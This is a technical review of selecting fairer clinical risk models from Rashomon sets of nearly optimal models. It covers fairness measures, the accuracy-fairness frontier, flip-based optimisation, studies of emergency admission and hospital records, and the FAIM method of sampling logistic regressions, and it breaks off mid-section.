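# Choosing fairer clinical prediction models from sets of nearly optimal models (Rashomon sets)

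## Clinical prediction, fairness measures and sets of nearly optimal models

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses data about a patient to estimate the risk of an outcome, such as death within a year or admission to hospital. Developers usually train several candidates and keep the one that performs best. Often many other models would have performed almost as well, and these can treat women and men, or patients of different races, quite differently. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a chosen type whose performance lies within a stated tolerance of the best model or a reference model. To choose a fairer model from the set, a hospital decides how much performance it is willing to give up, then looks in the set for the model with the smallest difference between groups. Much of the research on this method uses data on credit, income and criminal justice,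 and those results may not hold for patients.

### From patient data to a decision

Hospital admission from the emergency department is a typical prediction task. Emergency departments are often overburdened, with many patients and few available physicians (Larburu, Azkue and Kerexeta, 2023, *Predicting Hospital Ward Admission from the Emergency Department*). If staff knew early on who would probably need a ward bed, they could start looking for one. In *FAIM*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) built admission models from demographic data, vital signs, health records and the triage score, which grades a patient's urgency on arrival. They used logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

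To act on a predicted risk such as 0.37, a hospital needs a threshold. The model flags only patients whose risk is above it, and staff might then request a bed for them. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Liu and colleagues picked the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This rule weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so a hospital that fears missed patients more than wasted beds might well want a lower threshold.

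AUC and calibration describe the predicted risks before any threshold is applied. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% are later admitted. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model makes its calibration poor but does not change its AUC, because the ranking stays the same.

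In this example, clinicians decide which patients to admit. If they have tended to send one group home too readily, the records contain that pattern, and a model that predicts the records perfectly will reproduce it.

### Four fairness measures on one table

Fairness measures compare figures like these across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, which is a patient characteristic such as race or sex. The size of the difference between groups is called the disparity. The example below uses invented counts for an admission model and two groups of 1,000 patients each.

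| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, and the model flagged them | 320 | 140 |
| Admitted, but the model missed them | 80 | 60 |
| Not admitted, but the model flagged them | 150 | 80 |
| Not admitted, and the model left them unflagged | 450 | 720 |

Statistical parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, regardless of which patients actually needed a bed. The model flags 47% of the 1,000 patients in group A and 22% of the 1,000 in group B, so the disparity is 25 percentage points.

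Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, the proportion of patients with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies. Here sensitivity is 80% (320 of 400) in one group and 70% (140 of 200) in the other, a disparity of 10 points. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which here are 25% (150 of 600) and 10% (80 of 800), a gap of 15 points. Liu and colleagues score equalised odds by the larger of the two gaps, so the disparity is 15 points.

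The balanced error rate combines the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses). Many authors take the mean of the two, but Liu and colleagues take the sum. The sum is 45% for group A (25% plus 20%) and 40% for group B (10% plus 30%), a disparity of 5 points, or 2.5 with the mean. This is the smallest disparity among the four measures. Group A's false positive rate is 15 points higher than group B's, but its false negative rate is 10 points lower, so the two differences largely cancel in the sum.

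With more than two groups, Liu and colleagues use the range, which is the highest group's value minus the lowest group's. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the sign of the difference between two groups, so readers can see which group gets more positive predictions. Its data concern income, credit and reoffending.

It would be convenient if a good enough model could bring all these disparities to zero at once. When the groups have different outcome rates, as they do here (40% and 20%), it generally can't. Suppose the developers repair the model until both groups have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Equalised odds now holds exactly. But the model flags 320 + 120 = 440 patients in group A and 160 + 160 = 320 in group B, which leaves a statistical parity gap of 12 points. In general, once equalised odds holds,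 that gap equals

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in outcome rates).

With unequal outcome rates it is zero only if the model flags patients with and without the outcome equally often, which makes it useless.

The same problem affects calibration if the flag is treated as a two-level risk score. After the repair, 320 of the 440 flagged patients in group A (73%) are later admitted, compared with 160 of 320 in group B (50%), so no single risk estimate for flagged patients can be correct for both groups. The mismatch disappears only if the model produces no false alarms.

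Some pairs of fairness measures can be satisfied together. A model that flags 350 patients in each group, 300 of them correctly in group A and 150 in group B, satisfies both statistical parity and equal opportunity, but its false positive rate is 8% in group A and 25% in group B. Someone therefore has to choose a measure before choosing the fairer model, and people disagree about which measure a hospital should use.

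### The Rashomon set

The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon* in his essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). In the film, four people witness the same violent incident, and in court they report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman saw something similar in statistics. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 candidate variables for a linear regression, and generally many of the resulting equations fit almost equally well, with a residual sum of squares (a standard measure of misfit) within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations, and no variable appears in all three.

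Breiman took this as a warning against reading too much into any one equation. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, also draw a more hopeful conclusion, that if accuracy alone does not single out one model, developers are free to choose among equally accurate models on other grounds, including fairness. They acknowledge a difficulty too, since a person who gets a bad result may ask why developers did not use an equally accurate model that would have given them a better one.

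The formal definition needs a class of models F (all logistic regressions on certain inputs, for example), a loss L(f) that measures how badly a model f does, a reference model f∗, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

{f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f∗) + ε}.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, use this additive form, with the share of wrong predictions as the loss; staying within 1% of the best model's accuracy means ε = 0.01. Others use a relative form,

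{f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) L(f∗)},

in which the tolerance is a fraction of the best model's own loss. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) has a definition of this kind, and so do Liu and colleagues.

The reference model f∗ is usually the model in F with the lowest loss, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) allows any reference model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives the example of a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries. Using current practice as the reference may be more natural for a hospital, since the set then contains every model in F that is not much worse than what it already uses.

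The choice of F matters just as much. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) places no restriction on F. Any way of assigning yes or no to N records counts as a model, which gives 2^N models, including many that no ordinary training method would produce. A study limited to logistic regression searches a far smaller space and may find less room to improve fairness.

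### What "1%" and "5%" mean

A tolerance of 5% means different things in different studies because they apply it to different quantities. Semenova and colleagues measure it in percentage points of accuracy. Dai and colleagues do too, but they measure from the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible if each person's true probability were known, which they have to estimate in practice. Liu and colleagues define their set by a relative increase in loss and also offer a version based on a relative fall in AUC; they note that earlier studies often set the tolerance at 5%. Langlade and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, at 1% to 20% of the difference between the best loss and the loss of a trivial classifier that always predicts the more common outcome.

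The invented table shows how far apart these are. The model there makes 370 errors in 2,000 patients. A trivial model that never flags anyone makes 600. Taking the table's model as the best available, and wrong predictions as the loss:

| Unit of the tolerance | "1%" allows | "5%" allows |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy | 20 extra errors | 100 extra errors |
| Relative increase in loss | 3 extra errors | 18 extra errors |
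| Share of the distance to the trivial classifier | 2 extra errors | 11 extra errors |
| Relative fall in AUC, starting from 0.80 | AUC of at least 0.792 | AUC of at least 0.760 |

So a "5%" set by one definition can be much stricter than a "1%" set by another. The AUC row does not convert into a number of errors. A relative increase in the loss that logistic regression normally minimises doesn't either, because that loss penalises poor probabilities as well as wrong decisions.

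*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 387,407 emergency encounters, shows how wide a 5% tolerance in AUC can be. A transparent model reached an AUC of 0.8168 and an opaque one 0.8208, a gap of about half a percent that most people would call a near-tie. A 5% tolerance below the better model would allow AUCs down to 0.780, a gap roughly ten times as large. Ordinary logistic regression, at 0.7420, falls outside even that range. A Rashomon set of logistic regressions on those data would take the best logistic regression as its reference, so every member could be "nearly optimal" while having a much lower AUC than other types of model.

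### Why near-ties arise

Noise in the outcome is probably the most important reason medicine has so many nearly optimal models. Whether a person develops a condition within the next year depends partly on chance events that no record contains, and Semenova and colleagues name medical data among their examples of noisy data. The arithmetic of Dai and colleagues shows how noise has this effect. If a patient's true probability of admission is 0.52, switching the prediction from admission to discharge lowers the chance of being right from 52% to 48%, which adds only 0.04 expected errors. In general, switching away from the more likely outcome adds |2p − 1| expected errors, where p is the true probability. With 1,000 patients and a tolerance of half a percentage point of accuracy, a model can make five more expected errors than the best model, so it can switch the predictions for any combination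 of up to 125 patients with a probability of 0.52. If every patient had a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, each switch would add 0.9 expected errors, and the same tolerance would allow only five switches.

Semenova and colleagues describe another way that noise can lead to near-ties, through the analyst's choice of model class. Noisy outcomes make the loss more variable, so models that look good on the training data do worse on fresh data. A careful analyst notices this in validation and moves to a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class is close to the best, which they observed on 19 datasets and proved for decision trees under certain assumptions. The number of near-optimal models does not necessarily increase, because the simpler class is smaller. But they also found that predictions within the Rashomon set tend to differ more as noise increases, even when the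 analyst does not move to a simpler class.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, remarks that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where outcomes are close to certain, as in recognising objects in images, where a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. A clinical task with a nearly deterministic outcome might therefore offer little choice among models.

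Correlated predictors are a further cause. Triage staff look at vital signs when they grade urgency, so a model can rely on either the triage score or the vital signs and produce much the same ranking. *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2025) describes how, across a Rashomon set, other predictors can make up for weaker reliance on one of them. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show how much models with similar performance can differ internally, though they use credit data rather than clinical data. They trained seven types of model to predict loan default, and test accuracy ranged only from 0.697 to 0.738. Shuffling the values of one variable, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of an additive model by 1%. This substitution can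 help fairness because a model can often do without a predictor that disadvantages one group. However, it also means that leaving out race does not remove the information about race in the other inputs.

Limited data also produce near-ties between models, but these are less trustworthy. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* explains that estimates vary more from one sample to the next when samples are smaller, and a small dataset is not enough to distinguish many models. Breiman could remove a random 2–3% of the training data and get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) raise the concern that many models are developed from small datasets, and show that the resulting instability eventually appears as poor calibration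 in new patients. More data would break some of these ties, but the outcome for a patient with a true probability of one half would remain just as uncertain. A fairer model chosen using a small dataset may therefore only appear to be nearly optimal.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends a simple way to guess whether a dataset has a large Rashomon set: run several quite different algorithms and see whether they perform about the same. The results are mixed for the 387,407 emergency encounters, where two flexible models perform almost equally well but logistic regression performs much worse.

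### Limiting disparity or limiting the loss of accuracy

The usual way to build a fairer model is to put a limit on disparity and then get the best performance available under it. With D(f) for the disparity of model f and δ for the limit:

minimise L(f) subject to D(f) ≤ δ.

Selection from a Rashomon set turns the problem around:

minimise D(f) subject to L(f) ≤ L(f∗) + ε.

Suppose a hospital has three candidate models. The baseline model, trained for performance alone, has an accuracy of 81.5% and a disparity of 10 points. The second has an accuracy of 81.0% and a disparity of 4 points, and the third has 78.0% and 1 point. If the hospital limits disparity to 2 points, it has to choose the third model and lose 3.5 points of accuracy. If it instead limits the loss of accuracy to 1 point, the fairest model it can choose is the second, with a disparity of 4 points.

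If both problems are solved exactly for every possible limit, they give the same accuracy-fairness frontier, which is the smallest disparity attainable at each level of accuracy. They differ in which quantity the hospital limits. Limiting the accuracy loss suits a setting where clinicians will not use a model that performs noticeably worse. That concern has some basis, since Liu and colleagues cite an empirical comparison in which existing methods for reducing bias lowered performance in about half of cases, and worsened both performance and fairness in a quarter of cases. They also object that the usual methods produce a single model at a given level of performance, when many models at that level may differ widely in fairness and in the inputs they rely on. Clinicians who can see the whole set can reject a model that scores well on fairness but relies on a predictor they distrust.

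This approach does not guarantee any particular level of fairness. The least unequal model within the tolerance may still be more unequal than the hospital should accept, in which case the hospital has to widen the tolerance, look at another class of models, or collect better data.

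## How much fairness can change at almost the same accuracy

The fairness that a hospital can gain within a given tolerance depends on the least unequal model in its Rashomon set. For a tolerance ε, the disparity of that model is

D\*(ε) = min { D(f) : f ∈ F, L(f) ≤ L(f∗) + ε }.

The accuracy-fairness frontier is the graph of D\*(ε) against ε. It can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because every model that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one. If the curve drops steeply near ε = 0, the hospital can gain a lot of fairness by giving up a little accuracy, but if it is flat there, giving up that accuracy would barely improve fairness.

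*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes this curve as a Pareto front, the set of pairs of accuracy and absolute disparity that no other model beats. Its class F contains all measurable functions, which in practice means any rule that turns a patient's data into a prediction.

Developers see only the models they have trained, not the whole class. Of the three candidate models in the earlier example, the fairest within 1 point of the best accuracy (81.5%) has a disparity of 4 points. So D\*(0.01) is at most 4 points, but it could well be lower, since there may be an untrained model with an accuracy of 81.2% and a disparity of 2 points. A sample of models therefore gives an inner estimate of the frontier. The hospital can reach every point on this estimate, and the true curve lies on or below it. *FairPOT* (2025) draws its frontier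 this way, discarding every model that another one beats on both AUC and disparity. If the search is poor, the estimate can exaggerate how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

Limited data can instead make the lowest achievable disparity look smaller than it is, because each model's measured disparity is an estimate and the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too small. Earlier theory assumed full knowledge of how patient data and outcomes are distributed. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) works out how much is lost by estimating from a finite sample, which depends partly on the number of people in each group.

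A hospital that already uses a model may only want to know whether that model lies above the frontier. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test of whether an algorithm could be made fairer without losing accuracy, and applied it to a healthcare algorithm in which Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in 2019. In this report's terms, the current algorithm is the reference model and the tolerance is zero.

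### Finding the cheapest flips

Dai and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by computing the fairest model directly. They start from the Bayes-optimal classifier, which flags everyone whose true probability p of the outcome is above 0.5. They then describe any other model by its flip vector θ, a list of N zeros and ones with a one for each person on whom the model disagrees with the optimal classifier. Each flip adds |2p − 1| expected errors, as explained earlier, so

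accuracy(θ) = best accuracy − (1/N) Σ θᵢ |2pᵢ − 1|.

The Rashomon set then consists of all flip vectors whose costs |2pᵢ − 1| add up to no more than Nε.

Finding the fairest member is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight a bag can hold. Here each item is a flip of one patient's prediction. Its weight is |2p − 1|, its value is how much it narrows the gap between groups, and the bag's capacity is Nε. The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always finds the exact answer.

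Statistical parity is an easy case. Suppose the optimal classifier flags a larger share of group A than of group B. Only two kinds of flip narrow the gap: removing the flag from a patient in A narrows it by 1/|A|, where |A| is the size of the group, and adding a flag for a patient in B narrows it by 1/|B|. All useful flips within a group narrow the gap equally, so it is best to start with those that lose the least accuracy, and the only open question is how many to make in each group. The algorithm sorts the candidates in each group by the accuracy lost. It makes as many flips in A as the allowed loss permits and uses any remainder for flips in B. Then it undoes the flips in A one at a time, starting with the one that loses the most accuracy, uses the freed allowance for more flips in B, and keeps the best combination found. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as N log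 N, where N is the number of records. For 184,308 records that is a few million steps, which a laptop does almost at once.

Equal opportunity is a little harder because the flips no longer have equal values. Flagging someone very likely to have the outcome raises the group's expected sensitivity more than flagging someone unlikely to have it. Dai and colleagues therefore rank the flips by value per unit of accuracy lost and work down the list until the next flip would exceed the allowed loss. This also takes N log N time, and the remaining disparity exceeds the minimum by order 1/N, which is negligible in a large dataset. The same method works for false positive rates.

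The method also works when missed patients and false alarms are not equally bad. If a hospital considers a missed patient four times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.2. The predictions that can be flipped with little increase in weighted error are then those for patients with risks near 0.2.

### An example with ten patients

Suppose five patients in group A have true admission risks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.2, and five in group B have risks of 0.85, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. The optimal classifier flags four patients in A and two in B, so the statistical parity gap is 0.4. Its expected accuracy, the average chance that a patient's prediction is correct, is 73.5%.

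Each useful flip narrows the gap by 0.2, so two are enough to close it. In group A, the flip that lowers expected accuracy least is for the patient with a risk of 0.55, with a loss of |2 × 0.55 − 1| / 10, or one percentage point. In group B, it is for the patient with a risk of 0.45, also with a loss of one point. After both flips, the model flags three patients in each group, and its expected accuracy is 71.5%. The frontier for these patients therefore falls in steps, with D\* equal to 0.4 for tolerances below one point, 0.2 from one point up to two, and zero from two points on. Making both flips in group A instead would have lowered expected accuracy by five points, because the next smallest loss there is four points, for a patient with a risk of 0.7.

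| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Expected sensitivity | 94% | 76% | 63% | 83% |
| Expected false positive rate | 57% | 32% | 20% | 41% |
| Expected accuracy | 75% | 73% | 72% | 70% |

Expected sensitivity is the expected number of flagged patients who need admission, divided by the expected number who need it. It falls from 2.95/3.15 to 2.40/3.15 in group A and rises from 1.45/2.30 to 1.90/2.30 in group B. Over all ten patients, the expected number of correct flags falls by only 0.1, so the flips mostly move correct flags from group A to group B. Overall accuracy falls by two points, while sensitivity for group A falls by 18. The sensitivity gap reverses, from 31 points in favour of A to 6 points in favour of B.

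### Results on credit, income and hospital data

Dai and colleagues ran the method on three datasets that fairness researchers often use as benchmarks. Only one, Heritage Health, contains health data. Its outcome is whether a person spends any days in hospital that year, and the sensitive attribute is age (60 and over versus under 60). The experiment therefore did not test fairness by race or sex in healthcare.

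| Dataset | Records | Outcome | Outcome rates by group | Accuracy of logistic regression | Accuracy loss that closes the statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | High credit risk | Women 35.2%, men 27.7% | 73.7% | 0.4 points |
| Adult | 46,443 | Income over $50,000 | Women 11.2%, men 30.9% | 84.4% | Slightly over 2 points |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | Any days in hospital | 60 and over 19.6%, under 60 10.6% | 86.2% | Under 0.5 points |

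The true probabilities are unknown in real data, so the researchers estimated each person's probability with a logistic regression trained on other people. They got very similar results for equal true positive rates and for equal false positive rates. Adult probably requires the largest loss of accuracy because its groups differ most in their outcome rates, and because fewer women than men have probabilities near 0.5, where flipping a prediction reduces accuracy only slightly. Dai and colleagues consider a loss of about two percentage points acceptable, citing case studies from lending. In a hospital, that loss would mean about 200 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 patients.

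The Heritage Health result looks less impressive given how few people in the dataset spent time in hospital. Only about 14% did, so a model that flags nobody would be right for 85.8% of people, just 0.4 points less than the logistic regression. Such a model treats both age groups identically but is useless. A tolerance of half a point of accuracy would allow it, so closing the gap between the groups within that tolerance proves little. The researchers repeated the analysis with boosted trees, which reached 88.8% accuracy, three points above the model that flags nobody, and saw no notable difference in the results. Closing the gap therefore probably does require little loss of accuracy, but accuracy is a weak safeguard when the outcome is uncommon. A tolerance in AUC or sensitivity would exclude the useless model.

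The same experiments show that a developer is unlikely to get close to the fairest model by luck. The 950 models that the researchers drew at random from the Rashomon set for each tolerance were far less fair than the optimum. On German Credit with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of about 40 random models would reduce the disparity by 46%, while the optimal flips removed all of it and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Random flips affect both groups and go in both directions, so their effects on the disparity largely cancel.

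A model picked at random from the set typically loses almost as much accuracy as the tolerance allows and gains little fairness. It loses this much accuracy because the number of models grows so quickly with the tolerance that almost all of them lie near the limit. On German Credit, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points increases the set from about 5 × 10^65 models to 6 × 10^119.

Dai and colleagues also trained 1,000 logistic regressions for each tolerance, varying the strength of the penalty on large coefficients and other settings, and kept those within the tolerance. On Heritage Health, these models were better at reducing disparity than random draws from the full set, even though they used only about 2% of the tolerance on average. That is encouraging for hospitals, which are more likely to choose among logistic regressions than among arbitrary lists of predictions.

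### What the flips assume

The optimal flips depend on group membership. In the example with ten patients, the fair model flags a patient in B with a risk of 0.45 but not a patient in A with a risk of 0.55. No single threshold on the true risks can do that, so the hospital would need one for each group, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and would have to look up a patient's group before deciding. This may be uncontroversial if the groups are defined by age, but many people would object if they were defined by race, and in some settings that may be unlawful.

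Ordinary training would not produce many of the other members of the set, since a flip vector can give different predictions to two patients with identical data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that developers are not limited to one class of models and can also change thresholds or randomise some decisions. This is a reasonable answer for the optimum, since separate thresholds produce it, but it does not help a hospital that wants one model and one threshold for everyone.

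Their curve is therefore best read as a limit. If the estimated probabilities are right, no model using the same data can have a lower disparity at the same accuracy. Sampled models give a bound from the other side. The frontier for a trainable class such as logistic regression lies between the two bounds, and only a search within that class can find where.

### Separate thresholds in public policy

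Separate thresholds have also worked well in practice, though outside clinical prediction. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects. The closest to healthcare offered mental health outreach to 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, who had a history of mental health need and had recently been in jail, but its model predicted a return to jail rather than an illness. Another programme chose which apartment buildings to inspect in San Jose, California, and a third looked for 10,000 students in El Salvador at high risk of dropping out. The fourth used public data on teachers' crowdfunding requests.

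The researchers measured performance by precision, the share of selected people who had the outcome, and disparity by the ratio of sensitivities between groups. For each model, they chose a separate threshold for each group to equalise sensitivity while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, as a real programme would have to.

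Before the adjustment, sensitivity was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas data, and the disparity reached 250% in the student data. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities and changed precision by at most one percentage point in each of the four settings. These changes in precision were small and not statistically significant, but with few time periods to compare, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the adjustment has no effect on precision.

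In a first experiment on the Kansas data, every model the team trained showed a significant disparity before adjustment, so picking the fairest of the nearly optimal models would not have been enough. The team had to adjust the decision rule, which changed precision by only 0.06 percentage points on average.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy fell so little, without testing them. A programme with few places selects only people with high scores, and many people just above and just below such a cut-off have the outcome. Replacing a few selected people from one group with people from another therefore barely changes accuracy. The models also have to predict about equally well for each group, which is often not the case in hospitals. If the data are much less predictive for one group, its threshold has to move further to reach equal sensitivity, which produces more false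 alarms.

### Fairness penalties on hospital records

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), the largest clinical study of the trade-off, had much more discouraging results. It used hospital records from 198,644 patients at Stanford, insurance claims from about 8.1 million patients, and intensive care records from 26,170 patients in Boston. It covered 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and sensitive attribute. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days, and the attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age.

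For each combination they trained neural networks to minimise

prediction loss + λ × R,

where R measures how far the model departs from a fairness criterion and λ sets how heavily that counts. They tried ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. R came in six forms, covering statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, each with two ways of comparing groups. All of them compared the predicted risks themselves, not yes-or-no flags at one threshold. To satisfy such a criterion fully, a model has to treat the groups equally at every possible threshold.

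The penalties made performance within groups worse almost everywhere. Under the equal opportunity and equalised odds penalties, AUC and related measures generally declined for every group as λ increased, and calibration usually worsened too. In one case, readmission at Stanford with sex as the attribute, the strongest equal opportunity penalty increased the measured disparity it was meant to reduce, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

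Statistical parity penalties had more varied effects, and some did little harm. In predicting readmission at Stanford, one even raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The baseline model's AUC was 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. Apparently the baseline model was not the best available for Black patients, so the penalty could push it towards a better one.

A later clinical study, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, describes a similar concern that fairness constraints often fail to improve the model for any group and can worsen its fit or calibration for every group.

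### How far the findings agree

Pfohl and colleagues and Dai and colleagues agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about its size. Flipping a prediction away from the optimal one always lowers expected accuracy in that patient's group, unless the patient's risk is exactly 0.5. Under the flip analysis, every group should lose accuracy, as in the example with ten patients, where both groups lost two points.

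Much of the difference in size comes from what each study tried to equalise. A hospital can equalise the share of patients flagged by changing only the decisions near the threshold, without changing the predicted risks. Equalising the predicted risks is a much larger change. The ten patients have average risks of 0.63 in group A and 0.46 in group B. Giving both groups the same distribution of predicted risks also gives them the same average, so any method that does this will damage calibration by making the predictions for at least one group wrong on average.

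Equalised odds at every threshold requires the model to rank patients equally well within each group, so the groups' AUCs must match. For readmission at Stanford, the baseline AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. A model can always close such a gap by performing worse for the better-served groups, but improving predictions for the worst-served group may require information that the records do not contain.

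The training method probably also adds to the measured loss of performance. A penalised neural network may not lie on the frontier, so its results are an inner estimate, like those from any other sample of models. Pfohl and colleagues say that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with methods that set the fairness criterion as an explicit constraint. They also measured performance across a range of penalties, up to very strong ones, and did not look for the lowest disparity within a small fixed tolerance. A hospital therefore cannot use their results to estimate how much fairness it could gain by giving up half a point of accuracy.

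Access to the sensitive attribute does not explain the difference, since the neural networks also had race, sex and age among their inputs.

The two findings are compatible. A hospital that needs a yes-or-no flag at a single threshold, and is willing to set that threshold by group, may well be able to close a gap with little loss of accuracy. If clinicians read the predicted risks directly, or different wards apply different thresholds, the cautionary finding from the hospital records is more relevant. The evidence for a small loss comes from two non-medical datasets and one health dataset on which accuracy is a poor guide, so the size of the loss in clinical use remains uncertain.

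Most clinical research has changed how models are trained, the approach that loses more accuracy. Among 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 176 (65.9%) that changed the model's training and only 31 (11.6%) that adjusted its outputs afterwards. The clinical literature may therefore overstate how much accuracy adjusting thresholds would lose.

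### Newer clinical measurements

Later clinical studies have found smaller losses in accuracy in some tasks. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* reports results from two hospital cohorts for methods that aimed to equalize calibration or false negative rates, either across single attributes or across combinations such as race and sex. Average AUC stayed within 0.01 of the baseline throughout, and in one cohort it was 0.85 with and without debiasing. These AUCs are for all patients together, so they could hide the kind of within-group losses that Pfohl and colleagues found.

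The only visible loss of accuracy was in the other cohort, where balancing false negative rates across combined groups lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of sensitivity, from 0.67 to 0.64. Precision fell only at very high thresholds, where the model flags few patients, and was almost unchanged wherever sensitivity exceeded 50%. This hardly matters for a hospital that wants to find most admissions, but it might matter a lot for a care programme with very few places, which would use these high thresholds. That seems to conflict with Rodolfa and colleagues' suggestion that improving fairness reduces accuracy only slightly when resources are scarce.

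Skin lesion classification gives a less favourable result. In *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, the configuration with the best combined ranking on one dataset had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) 5.58% below its baseline's. On that dataset and another, the models without bias mitigation performed best. The ranking rewarded fairness on several measures at once, so the 5.58% loss applies only to the compromise it favoured. A hospital with a tolerance of 1% would have chosen a less fair configuration with a smaller loss.

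The choice of method also depends on what a hospital can change. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, on medication for opioid use disorder, compares reweighting the training data, training under fairness constraints and adjusting thresholds, and concludes that none is best everywhere. Adjusting thresholds suits a hospital that has bought a fixed model from a vendor and cannot retrain it. It has no Rashomon set to choose from, but it can still move along the part of the frontier that can be reached by changing thresholds.

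All these methods take the data as given, but better data can change which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested this on two collections of intensive care records by adding whole sources of data to the training set. It found no considerable trade-off between accuracy for all patients and accuracy for particular groups. Fairness here meant better predictions for a group, which is a different goal from equal rates of flags or errors, because more data can improve predictions for everyone and still leave a gap between groups.

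## Sampling fairer logistic regressions: the FAIM method and its results in emergency care

FAIM (fairness-aware interpretable modeling) uses hospital records to generate a Rashomon set of hundreds of logistic regressions that predict almost equally well. It then ranks them by fairness so that clinicians can choose one. Liu and colleagues tested it on admissions from emergency departments in Boston and Singapore. In both cities, the chosen model had smaller gaps between subgroups than the baseline model and almost the same AUC. However, much of the improvement also appeared when the team simply left race and sex out of the inputs.

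### Four starting models

FAIM starts from ordinary logistic regression, which in symbols is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ.

Here p is the patient's risk, each x is an input, and its β is the weight, or coefficient. With race and sex as the sensitive attributes, there are four sets of inputs: all of them, all except race, all except sex, and all except both. FAIM fits the best model for each set, and the model that uses all the inputs is the baseline.

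A logistic regression without race is the same as one with race whose race coefficients are all zero, so the three extra fits add no new models in principle. They matter because the next step draws coefficients at random from a continuous distribution, which practically never produces a coefficient of exactly zero. Without the extra fits, every sampled model would use race at least a little.

FAIM keeps a set of inputs only if the best model using them is nearly optimal, with a loss at most 1 + ε₀ times the baseline's. If even the best model without race predicted much worse than the baseline, FAIM would exclude all models without race.

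### Drawing and rejecting coefficients

For each remaining set of inputs, FAIM draws new coefficient vectors around the fitted one:

β ~ N(β\*, kΣ\*), with k ~ U(u₁, u₂).

Here β\* is the vector of fitted coefficients and Σ\* is its variance-covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each coefficient is and how the uncertainties go together. The width factor k is a fresh random number for each draw, between two limits that the analyst sets. FAIM keeps a draw if

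L(β) ≤ (1 + ε₀) L(β\*)

and throws it away otherwise, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Analysts can also use AUC on separate validation data, in which case the condition is AUC(β) ≥ (1 − ε₀) AUC(β\*).

The matrix Σ\* makes the search efficient because draws shaped by it tend to shift weight between correlated inputs, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure. These shifts do little harm to performance, so fewer draws fail the test. The same sampling method does not work for decision trees, which have no coefficient vector to vary.

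The width factor matters more than it might seem to. For a model with d coefficients and n training records, a standard approximation gives the average increase in logistic loss as

kd / (2n).

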